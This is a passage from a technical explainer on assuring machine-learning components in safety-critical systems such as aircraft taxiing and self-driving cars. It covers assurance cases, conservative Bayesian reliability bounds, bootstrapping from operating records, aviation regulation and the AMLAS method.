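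Bloomfield and Rushby's other proposal is to narrow the operational domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic, so conventional guards may be enough. Where this is impractical, they suggest dividing the domain into small parts and giving each its own conventional guard. In slow traffic, the guard could be a radar that triggers the brakes. On a motorway, it could monitor the road further ahead using cameras and conventional image processing, and slow the vehicle. Another assured component has to determine which conditions apply, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without learned perception.

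On the runway, a clock could enforce the permitted hours, and a map with satellite navigation could keep the network from steering across intersections. Satellite navigation could also support the last guard. A position that may be wrong by 3 metres is accurate enough to stop a slow aircraft well before the edge of a runway 30 metres wide, though not to keep it within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Stopping on the runway is safe only if no other aircraft is about to use it, so this fallback also depends on air traffic control.

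## Combining the evidence into one argument

An authority deciding whether aircraft may use a learned taxiing system might have a proof about the system's guard, thousands of test runs of its network and a list of permitted conditions. None of these is enough for the decision on its own, so engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about the whole system.

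### A small assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the argument as a hierarchy in which a top claim depends on subclaims, and each subclaim depends on further subclaims or directly on evidence. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which also records the context and assumptions under which each claim holds (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

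Suppose the top claim is that the taxiing system causes accidents on a particular runway at an acceptably low rate. The system could cause an accident by letting the aircraft leave the runway or by stopping it in the path of a landing aircraft.

A conventional guard brakes the aircraft before it can run off the edge of the runway. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s on a runway 30 metres wide, and satellite navigation gives its position to within 3 metres. The brakes act within 0.4 seconds and slow the aircraft by 2.5 m/s². Even if it headed straight for the edge, it would travel 2 metres before the brakes acted and 5 metres while stopping. The edge is 15 metres from the centre line, so the guard must brake when the outer wheel appears to be 5 metres from the centre line. That leaves 10 metres to cover the position error and the stopping distance.

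| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard stops the aircraft before the edge, whatever the network outputs | Proof of the braking rule and of the program that applies it | Weaker brakes than the proof assumes |
| The position is never wrong by more than 3 metres | Receiver tests, and a monitor that compares two receivers | An error that both receivers share, such as a signal reflected off a hangar |
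| The system runs only on a dry runway in daylight | Tests of the lock that enforces these conditions | A dangerous condition that nobody listed |
| The guard stops the aircraft in at most one run in 1,000 | 2,995 random test runs without a stop | Test runs that differ from real use |
| Controllers fail to keep landing aircraft away after at most one stop in 1,000 | Records of other aircraft that stopped on runways | A stop that the controllers don't hear about |

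If the first three subclaims hold, the aircraft can't leave the runway, however badly the network performs. The network's failure rate affects only how often the aircraft stops. Together, the last two subclaims limit the risk from landing aircraft to about one in a million runs.

The last column matters as much as the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning no credible new fact would overturn it, and want critics to attack it before anyone relies on it.

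Assessors can also estimate the probability that each subclaim is false. Suppose their estimates are 1% for the first, 3% for the second and 1% for the third. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 5%, even if the doubts are related, so the assessors can be 95% confident that no design fault will ever let the aircraft leave the runway. Worn brakes and other physical breakdowns need a separate calculation.

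### From confidence to a failure rate

Conservative Bayesian inference connects confidence that a system has no faults, such as 95%, to a separate quantity, how often the system fails. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies it to self-driving vehicles.

Let θ be the confidence that the system has no faults, and let q be its unknown probability of failure on each use. With probability θ, q is zero. Otherwise q is positive, but nobody knows its value. A system with a given q gets through n uses and then fails on the next with probability q(1 − q)ⁿ. After n uses without failure, Bayes' theorem gives

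P(next use fails) = (1 − θ) E[q(1 − q)ⁿ] / (θ + (1 − θ) E[(1 − q)ⁿ])

where E is the average over the possible positive values of q. Assessors rarely have grounds for choosing that distribution, so the method puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, where it does most harm.

The expression q(1 − q)ⁿ is largest at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is just below 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. A system with a much higher q would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower q would be unlikely to fail next. Leaving out the second term of the denominator can only increase the result, so

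P(next use fails) ≤ (1 − θ)/(θen)

This bound is close to the exact worst case when θ is near 1. With θ = 0.95 and n = 10,000, it is 0.05/(0.95 × 2.718 × 10,000), or about 2 in a million.

Without any prior confidence, the same 10,000 uses support a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, by the 3/n rule. This is a confidence limit on the rate, while the bound with θ = 0.95 applies to the probability of failure on the next use. A closer comparison assumes that every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 in 10,000, still about 50 times that bound.

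The method also supports predictions over long periods. A system without faults never fails, so the chance of operating without failure is at least θ however long the system runs.

### What could justify the starting confidence

Most of the improvement comes from θ. After 10,000 clean uses, the formula gives 37 in a million with θ at 0.5 and 331 in a million with θ at 0.1. The second figure is no better than the limit from tests alone.

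For conventional software, engineers base θ on a careful development process, code analysis and proofs, but they can still be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

For most trained networks, the right value of θ is zero, because testers have seen them fail. Aircraft guided by TaxiNet strayed from the centre line, Whisper output sentences that were not in the audio, and verifiers found counterexamples even for the small ACAS Xu networks. Retraining may remove the known failures, but it gives no reason to think that none remain.

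A proof could support a high θ if its specification covered everything the system needs, on every possible input. The remaining doubt would be about the specification, the verifier and the arithmetic of the installed network. Such a proof is conceivable for a small control network with a few inputs, but nobody can write the specification it would need for a pedestrian detector.

Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence that a car's learned driving functions are free of faults, but they consider such confidence plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, where the hazards are few and well understood. The 95% in the taxiing example also comes from the guard and the conditions around it, not from the network.

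Assessors can start from a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some small limit. The simplest version treats the limit as the true rate. If the limit is one in a thousand, the method can't predict a lower rate even after a billion uses without a failure. To predict a lower rate, assessors need other evidence that lowers the limit.

Prior confidence may also reduce testing by less than the tenfold or hundredfold gains above suggest. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. Bishop and colleagues report that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than those drivers would still need 69 million miles.

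Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the most conservative assumption for one prediction isn't the most conservative for another, so an assessor who wants a limit on the failure rate instead of a prediction for the next use has to find the worst case again. They add that small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect.

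If an assessor allows for correlated results, a long run of tests without a failure may partly reflect the tendency of each result to repeat the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under the most cautious assumptions, confidence in a given limit can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate.

### Letting each period support the next

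A manufacturer can begin with a few vehicles for a short time and use their record to justify a larger fleet, a method engineers call bootstrapping. This way, it doesn't need confidence in the system's whole lifetime on the first day.

The length of future operation that a past record can support depends on θ. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor needs a θ of 0.82 to be 95% confident of no mishap over a future period as long as the past one, and a θ of 0.93 for a period ten times as long. With a θ of 0.5, the record supports the same confidence for a period only one fifth as long as the past one.

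Bloomfield and Rushby use the factor of ten to show how this could work. If a new system will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could support using it for that year. The first year's record would then support using it in the second year, when more copies are in operation.

A growing fleet uses up its supported hours faster. Suppose mishap-free operation supports five times as many future operating hours. With a constant fleet, two months without a mishap support the next ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, one year of production supports only about another year and a half. Five years of production would support another 7.2 years at the same rate, but only 5.8 years if the manufacturer then doubled production.

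A single mishap caused by the design invalidates this argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this strictness is appropriate early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no serious accidents. But a fleet of millions will eventually have serious accidents even if it is safe enough, and their method doesn't cover that stage.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping from test miles. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, as do phased releases of software updates. Those road users never agreed to take part in a test. He proposes bootstrapping instead from the safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

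Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable and experience then reduces it. Koopman's abstract is less favorable to the method than they suggest, because in it he also rejects "probably perfect" bootstrapping, which starts from confidence that the system has no faults.

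The argument is sound if θ is right, and the harm from a wrong θ falls on the public. If assessors claim a θ of 0.95 and authorise a period of operation ten times as long as the past one, the worst-case chance of a mishap in that period is about 4%. If the evidence justified a θ of only 0.5, the chance is about 40%. Assessors couldn't detect the mistake from the clean record, which would be the same in both cases. For a simple guard with a proof, independent reviewers can examine the grounds for θ. For a learned driving system without such a guard, Koopman's objection seems right.

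### What authorities accept

Regulators differ in how much they rely on probabilities. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators accept compliance with demanding development standards instead of asking manufacturers to demonstrate a failure rate for design faults in software. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument, one about production quality and one from independent checks, including statistical testing.

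The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that training has produced a component that meets its requirements. In a 2023 study, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could contribute, using the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from measurements of its condition. Two of its requirements were that small measurement errors must not change the estimate much and that the estimate must not rise when the measurements show more wear. A verifier can check both, but only tests against bearings with known lifetimes can show that the estimate is accurate.

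EASA's guidance reflects this division. It treats proof as one possible way to show that a network is stable, but tests on data not used in training are a basic requirement. Monitoring continues after approval. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, spoke of possibly certifying a learned traffic-detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

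The guidance is now becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its concept paper to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent.

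Manufacturers also need an agreed industry standard, and a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked on one since 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, while another EUROCAE listing gives the end of 2026. A manufacturer should confirm that a final version exists, and that its regulator accepts it, before basing a certification plan on it.

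### A method for the learned component

Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS, helps engineers to build the part of a safety case that concerns the learned component. It has six stages, each with a template for the argument. They illustrate it with a detector that finds road signs in a car's camera images:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.
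2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component. For the stop sign, engineers might specify how far away the detector must find it and in what weather.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements. A collection without snow-covered signs couldn't support a claim about winter.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way it learned.
5. Verify that the model meets its requirements on inputs outside the training data.
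6. Show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is installed in the car.

The example shows why average accuracy isn't enough. Reading a 60 mph sign as 30 mph and reading a 30 mph sign as 60 mph each count as one error, but they create different dangers. The detector can also read a sign correctly but misjudge its position. If a sign applies only to cars leaving a motorway and the detector places it over the main carriageway, the car might stop in fast traffic.

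Tests provide most of the evidence for the fifth stage, and a proof can add to it where engineers have a formal requirement, such as local robustness. The sixth stage needs tests of the whole system, and monitors can check during operation that the camera and surroundings match the assumptions in the case. When tests reveal a weakness, engineers return to the requirements or collect more data.

AMLAS organises the argument but doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument template where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They designed the method mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before installation, not for large language models. Someone assuring a program translator would need to adapt it.

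### After an update

Retraining doesn't invalidate the whole case.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and specification | Still valid if the component's job and operational domain stay the same |
| Labelled test inputs | Reusable if nobody used them to guide the retraining |
| Failure rate and conformal prediction ranges | Measure again |
| Proof about the network | Prove again, or bound the difference from the old network |
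| Proof that a guard works for any network output | Still valid |
| Measured detection rate of a monitor | Measure again |
| Proof that a translated program refines its source | Still valid for that program |

Retraining the component can lower the monitor's detection rate, because it may remove the failures the monitor used to catch and leave those it misses. This is easy to overlook because the monitor hasn't changed. Bishop and colleagues note that engineers can't estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it protects.

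A record of safe operation is also hard to carry over from one version of a learned component to the next. If engineers can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, they can count the old version's record toward it. For conventional software, a small, well-understood repair may justify this. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned component may make its failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement. A better average score doesn't show that the new version is at least as safe, because it may fail in cases where the old one worked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that reuse evidence from before a change, but these methods also require grounds for believing that the change was an improvement.

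In the taxiing example, replacing the network does not affect the first three subclaims, so θ can stay at 0.95. But the 10,000 clean runs used the old network, and the new one may steer the aircraft into situations that expose a hidden fault in the guard, so the cautious choice is to reset n to zero. The team has to repeat the 2,995 random runs anyway to show that stops are rare. If the aircraft stays on the runway in all of them, the bound on the probability that it leaves the runway in the next run is about 6.5 in a million. Another 7,005 clean runs would bring the bound back to about 2 in a million.

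Engineers should keep the measure of safety constant across updates, because changing it may hide a decline. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example from aircraft taxiing, where the system must disengage its learned perception after the aircraft strays a certain distance. If operators later allow a larger distance, the paper recommends still counting failures against the original limit. In another example, the system's risk category stayed the same after a change, but a finer measure showed that the risk was rising.
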